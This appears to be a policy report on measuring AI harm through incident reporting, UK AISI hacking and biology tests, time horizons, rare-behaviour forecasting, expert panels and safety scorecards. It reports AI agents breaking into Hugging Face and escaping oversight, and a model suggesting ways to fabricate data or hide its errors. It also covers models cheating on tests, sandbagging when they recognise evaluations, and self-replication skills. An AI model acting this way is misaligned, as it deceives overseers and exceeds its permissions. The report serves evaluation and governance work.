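4. Require more reliable ways of attributing an agent's actions.
5. Specify which data developers must preserve.
6. Try out safe harbours, which would give companies some legal protection when they report early and candidly.
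7. Require developers to plan how they will fix failures, check that they do it, and share the lessons across the industry.

The first two would help an indicator system most because they would add events frequent enough to count. Wei and Heim cite a hospital study in which fewer than 1 percent of reported safety incidents caused major harm and 82 percent caused none. They also cite an estimate that near misses are up to 300 times as common as harmful events. Nobody knows whether the ratio for AI is similar. Even if it were only a tenth as high, a board that saw one harmful incident a year would have about 30 near misses to study.

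Near misses are hard to define, and vague rules are easy to avoid. When US regulators left it unclear which documents about safety defects carmakers had to hand over, some manufacturers denied that there were defects or that the problems were related to safety. One of them later recalled its vehicles for those same problems. A rule that named specific events, such as an agent reaching an address outside its approved list, would leave companies less to argue about than a rule about "reasonably foreseeable" risk. But it would miss events its drafters had not thought of, so a board would probably need both kinds of rule.

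Without reliable attribution and preserved data, a board could know that an incident had happened but not which model caused it or whether two reports described the same event.

OpenAI voluntarily adopted part of this agenda on 16 September 2026, two days before GovAI's brief appeared. It promised to report unauthorised actions by its models, escapes from oversight and spontaneous coordination between AI systems, according to The Standard. The scheme covers every stage from development to public use, including isolated incidents and those that harmed no one. The company published six new cases that day, none with significant consequences. Besides the case of the model that cited its own document, they included one in which a model suggested ways to fabricate missing data or hide its errors.

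On paper, OpenAI's scheme is far broader than SB 53, and it includes cases that a count of injuries would leave out. But OpenAI decides what qualifies and can end the scheme at any time. A rival that published nothing would look safer to anyone who compared totals. The scheme is therefore useful as a source of examples, but it is a poor basis for ranking companies unless the others adopt the same definitions and let someone check their records.

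### Whether to protect companies that report

A candid report describes what failed, when engineers found out and which safeguards were missing. Hoefer points out that a plaintiff, regulator or prosecutor would want the same information. A company's lawyers therefore have good reason to keep reports short, or to discourage anyone from writing them.

Supporters of safe harbours can point to medicine and aviation. In one survey that Wei and Heim cite, 72 percent of physicians said they would be more likely to report incidents if courts could not order the release of the reports. In US aviation, staff send confidential reports to the space agency NASA, which does not regulate airlines, and with some exceptions the regulator cannot use the reports to punish anyone. The system has received more than two million reports since 1975. Firms that fear lawsuits may also keep fewer records, which would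 make later investigations harder.

NASA's similar system for railways did much worse. Only 23 of about 800 American railway companies took part, and some left because they thought it was ineffective. Wei and Heim doubt that AI developers would be much keener to join, since these companies compete fiercely and are reluctant to share technical details. The AI industry also has virtually no labour unions, which help run some of aviation's voluntary programmes.

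There is also evidence that accountability reduces harm. Wei and Heim describe a study of state laws that required companies to report data breaches to the attorney general. Complaints about identity theft fell by about 10 percent on average, possibly because companies became more careful. Some states had exempted breaches of encrypted data, and companies there did not report breaches even when the thieves had taken the key. Complaints about data breaches fell by 13 percent in states that closed this loophole. Clayton has said that companies are responsible if their AI products hack websites.

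These findings concern different events, so they conflict less than they seem to. The data breaches had already exposed people's information, whereas many aviation reports describe hazards that hurt nobody. Wei and Heim find that few systems try to serve both learning and accountability, and suggest that governments may need a separate system for each. For AI, that could mean mandatory reports with penalties once an outsider has been harmed, and protected reports for near misses. The protection could also cover only the report itself, so that a victim could still sue using other evidence. It's harder to decide how to handle a break-in like July's, which harmed another company but was also the year's most instructive failure.

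A safe harbour that worked would also sharply increase the number of reports in its first year, even if agents behaved no worse. A board should mark that year as a break in the series. It should not judge companies by the number of protected reports, since that would punish the most candid companies.

### What an official count could show with exposure data

Figures on exposure are almost entirely missing. Lebanon24 mentions that an unnamed laboratory disclosed six incidents in 141,006 evaluations, or about one in 23,500. This figure is third-hand, from a summary of an article that a security company sponsored, so it is useful mainly as an illustration. With only six incidents, the 95 percent confidence interval runs from about one in 64,000 evaluations to one in 11,000.

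Even so, evaluations accumulate fast enough to detect a large improvement within a few years. Suppose the laboratory's true rate is one incident in 23,500 evaluations and better safeguards halve it. The laboratory would need about 470,000 more evaluations to have a 79 percent chance of showing the improvement. At 141,000 a year, that would take three years and four months. Five similar laboratories could do it together in eight months if the safeguards worked equally well at all of them. Neither wait is short compared with the life of a model, but both are much shorter than the ten years needed to detect the same improvement from serious incidents that occur twice a year.

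The number of evaluations is also easy to manipulate. A developer could halve its incident rate by adding enough simple tests in which an agent has no chance to misbehave. A board would do better to ask for the number of hours in which agents could run code and had a possible route to the internet, and to report hacking tests separately from other work.

The count would still depend on how hard each developer looked. The federal guidance recommends testing monitoring systems by attacking them, and a board could use those tests to estimate what share of violations the monitors miss. If auditors staged 100 violations and the monitors caught 60, 12 detected incidents would suggest about 20 in all. This assumes that real violations are about as easy to detect as staged ones, which becomes doubtful if agents learn to hide their activity. The share of staged violations caught would also be a useful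 indicator, because a company could not improve it by reporting less.

With audited data of this kind, an official count could show whether agents in a given type of test were crossing their boundaries more or less often than a year earlier. It could also begin to show how often a crossing leads to harm. In about half of the roughly 30 accounts TechRadar counted, the incident affected someone outside the company. The share among all control incidents is probably lower, because those that affect outsiders are more likely to come to light. A complete record would correct this bias for harms like those of 2026, but not for catastrophes.

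## Controlled tests of AI systems as early indicators

Testers can give an AI model the same dangerous task ten times in a week, before its release and without hurting anyone. Capability evaluations can therefore produce data about harms that have never happened, unlike incident records. Governments and companies mostly use these evaluations to decide how to handle a particular model. Using them as an indicator is harder, because testers have to apply the same method to successive models and the scores have to be informative about the world outside the test.

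### From a set of tasks to a series

The UK AI Security Institute (AISI), a government organisation founded in 2023, has come closest to publishing such a series. Its *Frontier AI Trends Report* draws on two years of tests of more than 30 AI systems and covers models released up to October 2025. The tests cover hacking, chemistry, biology and some of the skills a system would need to escape human control.

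AISI tests hacking with 95 short tasks at four difficulty levels, according to Digital Watch's *GPT-5.5 ranks among strongest models in UK cyber evaluation*. In many of them, the model must break into a test system and retrieve a hidden piece of text, called a flag. These are easy to score because the model either retrieves the flag or doesn't. Laboratory instructions are harder to score, and AISI has language models grade them from one to ten. A grade below five means that something essential is missing. To check the grades, researchers tried some of the instructions in a real laboratory.

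A model may succeed at a task once and fail the next time, so AISI usually repeats each task ten times and averages the results. It then plots the best result any model has reached so far. In late 2023, the best models completed under 9 percent of apprentice-level hacking tasks, which suit someone with less than a year's experience. By 2025, they completed 50 percent.

A line showing the best result so far can never fall. That suits a warning system, because the line follows the frontier as models change. But a board couldn't use it to show that the models people use have become safer.

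Scores also depend on the test conditions. AISI limits how many tokens (short pieces of text) a model can process on each task, and it runs the model inside a scaffold, software that supplies tools and instructions. AISI raised one model's hacking score by nearly 10 percentage points by improving only the scaffold. Scores for the same model can also differ between publications. In April 2026, AISI's *Our evaluation of Claude Mythos Preview's cyber capabilities* reported a success rate of 73 percent for Anthropic's model on expert-level tasks. Digital Watch later reported 68.6 percent for Mythos Preview and 71.4 percent for OpenAI's GPT-5.5. The two Mythos Preview scores probably differ because the tasks or the version of the model had changed. Comparing GPT-5.5's score with the April figure would have wrongly ranked Mythos Preview higher.

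### A 32-step attack and its harder successor

Short tasks test one skill at a time, but a real intruder has to combine dozens of steps. AISI therefore built The Last Ones, a simulated company network of about 20 computers. The model starts with access to the network and has to complete 32 steps to take it over. AISI estimates that this would take a human expert 20 hours. AISI later built a harder simulation called Zero Energy.

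| Reported | Simulation | Model | Runs in which it completed the attack |
|---|---|---|---|
| April 2026 | The Last Ones | Claude Mythos Preview | 3 of 10 |
| May 2026 | The Last Ones | Claude Mythos Preview, newer version | 6 of 10 |
| May 2026 | The Last Ones | GPT-5.5 | 3 of 10 |
| December 2026 | Zero Energy | GPT-5.6 Sol | None |
| December 2026 | Zero Energy | GPT-6 Astra | 11 of 11 |
| December 2026 | Zero Energy | GPT-6.2 Astra | 12 of 12 |

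The May figures come from AISI's *How fast is autonomous AI cyber capability advancing?*. The rise from three completed attacks to six could be due to chance, because with ten runs each, two equally capable versions would differ by three or more about a quarter of the time.

No model had completed the attack before April, so an indicator that counted only complete attacks would have stayed at zero until then. The average number of steps completed gave earlier warning. In the April comparison, Mythos Preview completed 22 of the 32 steps on average, and Claude Opus 4.6, which never finished the attack, completed 16.

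By May, AISI was running out of difficult tasks. Only six of its short hacking tasks would take a human expert eight hours or more, and Mythos Preview completed all six on every attempt. Once models complete every task, they get the same score even if one is better than another.

Zero Energy was supposed to fix this. It has stronger security than The Last Ones and no route that the designers planted for the model to find. AISI spent five months on it, according to The Jakarta Post's *OpenAI models crack 'hardest' UK cybersecurity test* (2026). Engadget's *OpenAI's GPT-6.2 Astra cracks UK's hardest cybersecurity test in five hours* reported that AISI had predicted no model released in 2026 would solve it, but two models did so the first time AISI used it. Mathur explains in *OpenAI GPT-6 Astra and GPT-6.2 Astra solve hardest cybersecurity simulation* that GPT-6 Astra's count leaves out a twelfth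 run that an infrastructure fault cut short.

When models always succeed at a test, the time and money they need can still distinguish them. Help Net Security's *AI models crack AISI's hardened cyber range* (2026) gives a median of 42.6 hours and $429 per solution for GPT-6 Astra, and 15.4 hours and $168 for GPT-6.2 Astra. The five hours reported in headlines was the fastest run. Token counts would be a steadier measure than dollars because companies can change their prices.

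Replacing an easy test with a hard one also breaks the series. AISI ran an older model, GPT-5.6 Sol, on Zero Energy, much as American statisticians coded the same deaths under two classifications. But the old model always failed and the new ones always succeeded, so the results show that the new models are better but not by how much. Measuring the difference requires tasks that both old and new models complete some of the time. The series can also have gaps. AISI paused its riskiest hacking tests after an incident in August and, according to its *Building a more secure environment for evaluating dangerous capabilities* (2026), could resume most of its testing only around the start of October.

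### Why one model can have a time horizon of 11 hours or 270

A time horizon measures an AI model by the length of the tasks it can complete. METR, a research non-profit that tests AI agents, developed the method. Testers estimate how long each task takes a human expert, then find the task length at which the model succeeds a given share of the time, such as half. AISI uses a stricter threshold of 80 percent for hacking tasks, and put the horizon of Claude Sonnet 4.5, a 2025 model, at 16 minutes.

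In November 2025 AISI estimated that the hacking horizon of the best models was doubling every eight months. By February 2026 it had lowered that estimate to 4.7 months. A horizon of 16 minutes would grow to about 45 minutes in a year at the slower pace and about 94 minutes at the faster one. The February estimate stays between 4.1 and 5.0 months when any one model is left out. The next two models, Mythos Preview and GPT-5.5, did much better than the faster trend predicted.

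For these figures, AISI limits the models to 2.5 million tokens per task, compared with up to 100 million in the network attacks. Without the limit, the models would succeed so often that AISI could not calculate a horizon. The limit keeps the figures comparable over time, but it also means they understate what a well-funded attacker could do with the same model.

The scoring rule can matter even more. METR estimated one model's horizon at 11.3 hours, 71 hours or more than 270 hours, depending on how METR scored cheating. A model cheats if it gets a correct result in a way the testers did not intend, for example by finding the answer in a file instead of solving the problem.

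An invented example shows how the estimates can be so far apart. Suppose the longest tasks in a test take ten hours, and the odds of success halve each time task length triples. If the model completes 80 percent of the ten-hour tasks, its odds are four to one. They fall to two to one at 30 hours and to even at 90 hours, so its 50 percent horizon is 90 hours.

| Success on ten-hour tasks | Estimated 50 percent horizon |
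|---|---|
| 50% | 10 hours |
| 67% | 30 hours |
| 80% | 90 hours |
| 89% | 270 hours |

Every horizon below the first row is an extrapolation to tasks that nobody has given the model. If the model cheated on a fifth or more of the ten-hour tasks, counting those runs as successes rather than failures could move it several rows.

Every way of scoring runs in which a model cheats can bias the result. Counting them as failures understates the ability of a model that could have solved the task honestly, while counting them as successes credits the model with a skill it did not use. Excluding them distorts the result if models cheat more on hard tasks. A board could publish the figures from all three methods and also report the share of runs with cheating, which is arguably more relevant to safety than the horizon.

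### When a model recognises the test

Frontier models can sometimes tell a test from real use, so a model might sandbag, or deliberately perform worse than it could. When AISI instructed models to sandbag, some did so subtly. They can do badly on dangerous tasks while performing normally on harmless ones.

AISI tried two ways of detecting sandbagging, in which a model deliberately underperforms. One uses a monitor that reads the model's answers and written reasoning, and the other looks for signs of deception in the model's internal activity. In small models, the internal method worked well on both easy and hard tasks, but the monitor became less accurate as tasks got harder. Both did worse with a larger model on a complex task, perhaps because honest mistakes are hard to tell from deliberate ones. In the tests covered by its trends report, AISI had seen no model sandbag without being told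 to, though its methods could have missed it.

A high score on a hacking test is good evidence of capability even if the model recognises the test, because recognising it doesn't help the model break into a network. A low score is ambiguous, because the model may lack the ability or may have recognised the test and deliberately underperformed.

Tests of how a model chooses to behave can mislead if the model recognises them. Suppose an agent breaks a rule in 5 percent of real tasks and unrecognised tests, but never in a test it recognises. If it recognises 80 percent of tests, testers would measure a rate of 1 percent. If the next model behaves just as badly in real use but recognises 96 percent of tests, the measured rate would fall to 0.2 percent, and the published indicator would show a fivefold improvement. Testers could check for this by comparing test results with audited records of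 the same agents in real use.

### The biology trial

The evidence that models know a lot of biology is strong. According to AISI, every frontier model it tests can outperform human experts at answering questions about experiments that have gone wrong. AISI also asked people without a scientific background to write a plan for recovering a virus in the laboratory. Those who used frontier models had 4.7 times the odds of writing a feasible plan (95 percent range 2.8 to 7.9) as those who had only the internet. For example, if 20 percent of the internet group had succeeded, about 54 percent of the AI group would have.

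AI models that help novices plan laboratory work may not help them carry it out. *Measuring Mid-2025 LLM-Assistance on Novice Performance in Biology* (2026) reports a randomised trial in which 153 novices worked in a real laboratory on tasks that together model the production of a virus from its genetic material. One group could use AI models and the internet, and the other only the internet. In the AI group, 5.2 percent completed the core sequence, compared with 6.6 percent in the internet-only group. A board that had used knowledge tests to estimate what novices can do in a laboratory would have greatly overestimated the effect of these models.

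But the trial was too small to rule out a large effect of AI help in either direction. The percentages correspond to four people out of 77 and five out of 76. With so few successes, the result is compatible with AI help cutting the success rate to about a fifth or nearly tripling it. The researchers would have needed about 320 people in each group to have an 80 percent chance of detecting a doubling of the success rate. The AI group did somewhat better on four of the five separate tasks, though none of these differences was statistically significant.

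The trial used models from mid-2025, and developers had released newer ones by the time the results appeared. It also tested novices, so it offers little evidence about how much the same models would help a trained biologist. AISI reports that in its own studies, novices could succeed at hard laboratory tasks with a model's help, and that those who used the model more succeeded more often. The link between use and success could arise because more persistent participants both asked more questions and did better work.

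### From a test score to a level of risk

*Measurement challenges in AI catastrophic risk governance and safety frameworks* (Kasirzadeh, 2024) describes the gap between scores and risk as a measurement problem. Nobody can observe the risk of an AI catastrophe directly, so developers infer it from things they can observe, such as test results, much as a court might use someone's criminal record to estimate the risk that they will reoffend. The paper distinguishes between a measure's reliability, which is whether it gives consistent results, and its validity, which is whether it reflects what it is supposed to measure.

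The two Astra models succeeded in all 23 of their completed runs of Zero Energy. This result may not reflect the risk to a real company, because the test differed from a real attack in several ways.

| Feature of the test | Effect compared with a real attack |
|---|---|
| AISI had switched off the models' safeguards | Easier |
| No security team was watching or responding | Easier |
| A setup error let the models reach internal systems from the start | Easier |
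| AISI had turned off one of Windows' built-in protections | Easier |
| The network may have been more secure than many real ones | Harder |
| No human guided the model | Harder |
| The network used no cloud services | Unclear |

AISI called its findings "a floor, not a ceiling". That is reasonable for what these models can do under the test's conditions, since a better scaffold or a larger budget could only help them. But the result is not a minimum success rate against real companies, because four of the differences made the attack easier. Infosecurity Magazine's *UK Security Agencies Warn of Major Shift in AI's Offensive Capabilities* reports that Peter Haigh of the UK's National Cyber Security Centre said the test did not prove that AI can reliably break into any well-defended organisation today, but still urged companies to strengthen their defences.

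An average score can also hide the step that matters most. AISI tests the skills a model would need to copy itself across the internet without permission. The best models' success rate on these tests rose from under 5 percent in early 2023 to over 60 percent in the summer of 2025. Models did well at early steps, such as obtaining money and computing power, but badly at later ones, such as staying on a computer after copying themselves to it. If a model succeeded at four steps 90, 80, 50 and 20 percent of the time, the average would be 60 percent, but the chance of completing all four without retries would be about 7 percent.

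Measuring the other conditions for harm separately can narrow the gap. AISI records how long its experts need to get past the safeguards meant to stop a model from answering dangerous requests. For biological misuse, the time rose from ten minutes on one model to more than seven hours on another released six months later. However, AISI found a way past the safeguards of every system it tested, and protection was much weaker for some models and some kinds of request. These findings make the measure a less promising indicator than the biological misuse result alone would suggest.

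Safeguards also do little once a similar capability appears in an open-weight model, which anyone can download and modify. In July 2026 AISI reported that one such model, GLM-5.2, got as far in The Last Ones as Anthropic's Claude Opus 4.5. GLM-5.2 was released less than seven months after Opus 4.5. A board could publish this delay as an estimate of how long a developer's safeguards can keep a new hacking skill out of general use.

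Kasirzadeh also recommends that developers respond to uncertain scores by placing a model in a stricter safety level than its score requires, and by releasing it in stages with fresh evidence of safety at each one. She examined the first version of Anthropic's Responsible Scaling Policy, which assigned models to safety levels partly based on tests. The policy defined a catastrophe as thousands of deaths or hundreds of billions of dollars in damage, without a clear justification for those thresholds. It assessed models one at a time, even though several models could be dangerous together. It also relied on red-teaming, in which experts try to provoke dangerous behaviour, but other people may succeed where the experts fail.

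None of these methods turns a score into a probability of harm. Researchers could test whether scores predict harm by checking whether models with worse scores are later involved in more incidents per hour of use. This would be possible for fraud or unauthorised actions by agents if developers disclosed how much their models are used, but not for catastrophes, because there are no outcomes to compare the scores with.

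### Estimating behaviour too rare to see

A model can pass every test and still do something disastrous once in a billion requests. If a million test answers are all harmless, then by the rule of three, that rules out only harm rates above about three in a million. A popular system may receive many millions of requests a day, so even a rate below that limit could cause harm daily.

*Forecasting Rare Language Model Behaviors* (Jones, Tong and colleagues, 2025) uses the fact that some requests are much riskier than others. For each request in a test, the researchers estimate the chance that the model will respond in a specified harmful way. This works even when the chance is far too small to observe by repeated sampling, because a language model assigns a probability to every piece of text it might produce. The researchers then study how the highest estimate grows as they include more requests.

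The extrapolation relies on a result from the statistics of extreme values. The researchers convert each chance p into a score, −log(−log p), which rises as p rises. Among the riskiest requests, the logarithm of the share of requests above a given score tends to fall in a straight line as the score rises. The researchers fit the line to the highest scores in the test and extend it to the number of requests expected in real use. A straight line implies that each tenfold increase in requests reduces the number of zeros in the riskiest request's odds by the same factor, which is one half in this invented example.

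| Number of requests | Chance of harm from the riskiest one | |
|---|---|---|
| 100 | 1 in 10,000,000,000,000,000 | Measured |
| 1,000 | 1 in 100,000,000 | Measured |
| 10,000 | 1 in 10,000 | Predicted |
| 100,000 | 1 in 100 | Predicted |
| 1 million | 1 in 10 | Predicted |

The line predicts that a million requests will include one with a 10% chance of producing the harmful response, even though someone who ran the 1,000 test requests and read the answers would almost certainly see nothing wrong.

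Jones and colleagues found that such forecasts worked for up to a thousand times as many requests as they had tested. A system with hundreds of millions of users would need a longer extrapolation unless the test was very large. The forecast depends on real requests resembling the test requests. If users find a new way past the safeguards and share it online, the riskiest requests will be of a kind missing from the test, and the extrapolation will not predict them. The method also cannot forecast a kind of harm that nobody thought to specify.

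The Alignment Research Center's *Estimating Tail Risk in Neural Networks* attempts to estimate the chance that a model gives a catastrophic response, without finding any request that causes one. It writes this chance as P(C(M(x))), where x is a random request, M(x) is the model's response, and C is a detector that recognises catastrophic responses.

A neural network processes a request in layers, each of which turns one set of numbers into another. The proposed method represents the possible requests as a probability distribution, such as a bell curve with many dimensions. It then estimates how each layer changes that distribution and calculates how much of the final distribution falls in the region the detector classifies as catastrophic. This could in principle give the probability of an event too rare to appear in any sample.

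To estimate very small probabilities, the researchers have to combine the probabilities of more common events. In their example, a response is catastrophic only if 20 internal features are all active at once. If each is active 1 percent of the time and they are independent, the chance is (1/100)^20, or 10^−40. But if one unusual request in a million activates all 20 together, the true chance is at least one in a million, and the estimate is too low by a factor of at least 10^34. Analysts of nuclear accidents face the same difficulty when one fault disables several safeguards, but they understand their equipment far better than anyone understands the inside of a frontier model.

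An inexact estimate could still be useful. A model that was only pretending to be safe would sometimes mistake real use for a test or the reverse, and its chance of catastrophic behaviour should be much higher than that of a model that is actually safe. But nobody yet knows how to build the detector. The researchers also say that their method has not beaten importance sampling, an older technique that tests more of the riskier inputs and then corrects for that oversampling. This is still a research programme, and a board could not yet base a published figure on it.

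### A dashboard of leading indicators

Because every measure has such weaknesses, several researchers want to track many at once. Sarma, Bhatt and colleagues (2026) propose "integrated dashboards" to warn of rapid gains in AI capability in *Artificial General Intelligence Forecasting and Scenario Analysis*, a RAND report drafted mostly by language models under human direction. The research organisation Epoch AI already tracks the first row of the table below, and the proposal would add the other three.

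| What the dashboard would track | Example | Who has the data |
|---|---|---|
| Computing power and costs | Cost of training a frontier model | Epoch AI and other outside researchers, often as estimates |
| AI's contribution to AI research | Share of standard research tasks that agents complete | Testers and developers |
| Developers' tests against their risk thresholds | Results on hacking and biological weapons | Mostly developers |
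| Adoption | Use of autonomous agents in safety-critical work | Developers and their customers |

If AI systems did much of the work of building their successors, capabilities could improve inside a company faster than outsiders could respond. *Measuring AI R&D Automation* (2026) proposes metrics for AI's contribution to AI research and assigns companies, governments and independent organisations roles in collecting them. Companies hold the most informative figures, such as the share of experiments that agents run. Sarma and colleagues suggest that developers start recording these figures in a standard format now so that they could share them with regulators later.

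The dashboard would need frequent updates. In early 2026, Sarma and colleagues wrote that frontier models had limited ability to carry out complex operations on their own in fields such as hacking. That April, AISI reported the first complete run of the 32-step attack.

They also advise against treating the indicators as trip wires that automatically trigger a response. They argue that AI systems have already passed thresholds that would once have seemed remarkable, and that policy did not change dramatically after any one of them. Thresholds are hard to set in advance, and people dispute their significance once a model crosses them. But the same history could also support automatic responses, because few governments had committed to doing anything when a threshold was crossed. A modest commitment, such as an outside review within 30 days, would avoid both problems, and Sarma and colleagues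 themselves recommend clear triggers for reassessing plans.

For a public board, the proposal's main limitation is that it would track how fast AI is advancing and how widely people use it, but not harm or near misses. All of its indicators could rise in a year when AI became safer, and they probably would, because developers can improve safeguards and capabilities at the same time.

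## Forecasts, surveys and scorecards

No test score gives the probability of a catastrophe, so some researchers ask people to estimate it. Others ask experts to grade how carefully companies or governments behave. Both kinds of judgement can cover harms that have never happened, but they record what people believe or what organisations have disclosed. It is hard to tell how closely either follows actual harm.

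### How the expert panel works

The Forecasting Research Institute, a US research organisation, surveys its Longitudinal Expert AI Panel every month. Its *Wave 2* (2025) reports that 277 experts answered one early survey: 63 computer scientists, 57 people from industry, 60 economists and 97 researchers at policy think tanks. The institute put the same questions to 1,022 members of the public and to 58 superforecasters, people who had done unusually well in earlier forecasting contests.

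"Longitudinal" means that the institute surveys the same people each time. If it drew a new sample for each survey, the median could change simply because different people had answered. Sarma and colleagues suggest that a fixed panel may help separate real changes of mind from noise and show which experts respond best to new evidence. Even with a fixed panel, answers can depend on how a question is worded or on a number the expert has just read, and someone has to decide who counts as an expert.

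Panel members also say how sure they are. For example, the institute asked how much the top AI companies would be worth per employee in 2026. The median expert gave a 25 percent chance of $13 million or less and a 25 percent chance of $21 million or more. If experts judge their own uncertainty well, the true answers to questions like this should fall between their two limits about half the time.

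A median on its own leaves out most of this information. Murphy, Rosenberg and colleagues (2025), in *The Longitudinal Expert AI Panel*, found that about half the variation in the forecasts came from each expert's own uncertainty and half from disagreement between experts. Summaries can also mislead. Good Judgment, a company that sells superforecasters' predictions, complained in *What Superforecasters Actually Said About ForecastBench* that the institute's blog post about a later survey, on how soon AI systems will out-forecast people, gave a very different impression from the full report. Good Judgment has a commercial interest in that subject, but anyone could check the complaint because the institute had published both documents.

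### What the forecasts got wrong

In late 2025 the Forecasting Research Institute asked the panel about a set of very hard programming problems. The median expert expected the best AI model to solve 14 percent of them in 2026 and 33 percent by the end of 2030. OpenAI's GPT-5.2 reached 33 percent soon after the survey closed, according to the institute's *What Experts and Superforecasters Think About the Future of AI Research*. That was almost five years earlier than the median forecast.

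The forecasting error looks smaller when counted in problems. According to a note below the institute's post, the set contained only 15, so GPT-5.2 had solved five and the experts had expected about two. When the institute asked the question, no model had solved more than one, though the top four had solved three between them. A difference of three problems is weak evidence by itself, but it is consistent with an earlier study in which the institute found that experts and superforecasters had also underestimated progress on tests of mathematics, general knowledge and reading comprehension.

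Other forecasters have done better. Epoch AI's *How well did forecasters predict 2025 AI progress* checked a separate survey and found the median forecasts about right on two tests and fairly close on two more. But the median was 20 percentage points too low on Cybench, which tests hacking, the area in that group most closely tied to a severe harm. Epoch AI suggests that some respondents expected the test to be hard and did not extend the existing trend.

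A standing board couldn't correct for this by raising every forecast, because the errors differ from test to test. It could publish each old forecast beside the actual result, as it should with estimates of late reports.

### Why a good record on ordinary questions is not enough

Forecasters are well calibrated if the events they call 20 percent likely happen about 20 percent of the time. To check this, researchers need many resolved questions. They often use the Brier score, which for a single yes-or-no question is

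(forecast probability − outcome)²

where the outcome is 1 if the event happened and 0 if it did not. Someone who gives 80 percent to an event that happens scores 0.04, and someone who always says 50 percent scores 0.25. Lower is better. In the Forecasting Research Institute's *How well can large language models predict the future?*, superforecasters averaged 0.081 on questions about real events, compared with 0.101 for GPT-4.5, the best model in that comparison.

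Suppose two forecasters give identical answers to 200 ordinary questions, but one puts the chance of an AI catastrophe this year at 0.1 percent and the other at 5 percent. If nothing happens, the forecaster who said 5 percent scores 0.0025 on that question and the other scores almost zero. Their average scores over all 201 questions differ by about 0.00001. The gap between superforecasters and GPT-4.5 was more than a thousand times as large. The two forecasters therefore have practically the same record, although one thinks a catastrophe is 50 times as likely as the other does.

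Waiting would separate them only slowly. By the rule of three, it would take about 60 quiet years to rule out the pessimist's figure.

A good forecasting record shows that someone weighs evidence carefully and avoids overconfidence, which is a reason to take that person's view of a catastrophe more seriously. But ordinary questions offer precedents and quick feedback on mistakes, and a catastrophe from loss of control offers neither. Forecasters who do well by assuming that next year will resemble this year may do worst on such a catastrophe, which is the event a board most wants to anticipate.

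A board could get more from a panel by asking about outcomes that will soon be known, such as the number of control incidents companies will report next quarter. The board could score these forecasts within months, and a sudden rise in the forecasts might give it some warning before the reports arrive. It could still publish estimates of catastrophic risk, as long as it showed their full range and presented them as opinion.

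### What opinion surveys measure

Surveys of the general public mostly measure worry and trust. The Pew Research Center has asked American adults since 2021 how they feel about the growing use of AI in daily life. The share who were more concerned than excited rose from 37 percent in 2021 to 52 percent in 2023 and was 50 percent in 2025. Public concern barely changed between 2023 and 2025, while AISI's tests showed AI models becoming much better at hacking, so the level of concern would have been a poor warning of that improvement.

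People can also be both worried and hopeful about AI, for example because they expect it to bring better medicine and more fraud. Help Net Security reports that Stanford's 2026 AI Index found rising optimism about AI around the world alongside continued nervousness. Trust is also hard to interpret, because a company can earn it by behaving well or by advertising well.

Governments still have good reasons to track these opinions. Public fear can affect whether people accept a useful technology, and people who trust nobody may ignore a genuine warning. But a dashboard should not present a fall in worry as an improvement in safety. Surveys that ask about experience can measure harm, as the ten-country survey on sexual deepfakes did, although it also relied on people's own accounts.

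### Grading AI companies

In the Future of Life Institute's *AI Safety Index* (2026), seven reviewers graded nine companies on their safety practices. The institute is a non-profit that campaigns to reduce large-scale risks from technology. The index has 37 indicators in six domains: risk assessment, current harms, safety frameworks, existential safety (plans for controlling AI that could match or exceed human abilities), governance, and information sharing.

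The institute's staff collect evidence from public documents and a questionnaire for companies. Reviewers then give each company a letter grade, from A (4 points) to F (0 points), in the domains they know about. The institute averages the reviewers' grades in each domain, then averages the six domain scores. Reviewers decide how much each indicator within a domain matters, and the institute keeps their individual grades confidential, so outsiders can read the evidence but cannot reproduce the result.

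The table compares the summer 2026 edition with the one published in December 2025, the Future of Life Institute's *AI Safety Index* (2025).

| Company | December 2025 | Summer 2026 | Answered the questionnaire |
|---|---|---|---|
| Anthropic | 2.67 (C+) | 2.66 (C+) | Both times |
| OpenAI | 2.31 (C+) | 2.28 (C) | Both times |
| Google DeepMind | 2.08 (C) | 2.01 (C) | Both times |
| Meta | 1.10 (D) | 1.32 (D+) | 2026 only |
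| Z.ai | 1.12 (D) | 0.88 (D−) | Both times |
| Alibaba Cloud | 0.98 (D−) | 0.87 (D−) | Neither time |
| xAI | 1.17 (D) | 0.65 (F) | 2025 only |
| DeepSeek | 1.02 (D) | 0.47 (F) | Neither time |
| Mistral | – | 0.33 (F) | No |

OpenAI's grade fell because its score dropped by 0.03, just enough to cross the boundary at 2.3. If five reviewers grade each domain, lowering one grade by one step, for example from B to B−, reduces a company's score by 0.01. Three such changes among 30 grades would explain OpenAI's drop. Two of the eight earlier reviewers had also left the panel, and one of the seven in 2026 was new. The large gap between the top three companies and the rest is much firmer evidence than any of the small changes in score.

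Meta climbed from sixth place to fourth, while xAI fell from fourth to seventh. They were the only two companies whose participation in the questionnaire changed. Taking part is one of the indicators, and the answers give reviewers more to credit. Participation cannot fully explain the changes in rank, because reviewers also criticised xAI for having no visible safety team and for gaps in its testing. But the Future of Life Institute acknowledges that it is hard to tell poor transparency from poor practice.

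Averages can also hide changes that reviewers consider important. The 2026 edition criticises Anthropic for weakening its commitment to pause development, yet the company's grade for safety frameworks rose from C+ to B− and its total hardly changed.

Despite its name, the "current harms" domain relies mainly on tests of models and on safeguards, not on counts of outcomes. In 2026 the institute added indicators on military use and on how companies respond to serious incidents. The institute acknowledges that the domain probably understates harm because it leaves out much that is hard to measure or blame on one company. Another indicator is whether a company has endorsed a 2025 statement against developing superintelligence under present conditions. The institute organised that statement, so a company can lose credit for disagreeing with the institute's policy views.

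The 2026 edition covers evidence up to 3 June, before OpenAI's agents broke into Hugging Face. The institute had just named OpenAI the leader in risk assessment for its broad tests and its use of outside testers. The break-in shows that a company can test for many dangers and still fail to contain the model it is testing, but one such incident does not show that the reviewers were wrong about OpenAI's risk assessment.

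### Scoring what companies promise

*Evaluating AI Providers' Frontier Safety Frameworks* (Stelling, Murray and colleagues, 2025) is a narrower scorecard. It scores the safety frameworks of 12 companies, the documents in which developers say how they will manage catastrophic risks. The researchers, from the non-profit SaferAI, used 65 criteria based partly on practice in aviation and nuclear power. They published a score, supporting quotations and their reasoning for all 780 combinations of company and criterion, so readers can check every score.

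Anthropic scored highest with 34 percent and Cohere lowest with 8 percent. The median was 18 percent. A company that matched the best of the 12 on every criterion would have scored 54 percent, so most could improve a great deal by adopting provisions that others already have. Only five companies scored above zero for involving internal auditors.

These scores measure promises, so a company with careful engineers and a vague document would score badly. A company could also write a detailed document and then ignore it. Stelling and colleagues give the example of xAI, which released Grok 4 without the report on test results that its framework had promised. They also did not judge the quality of the promised processes, so a company could get credit for setting a danger threshold even if it was far too high.

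Independence is also a problem, because SaferAI helped write the framework of G42, the Emirati company that came third. The researchers disclose this, and readers can examine G42's marks because the organisation published them as well as the ranking.

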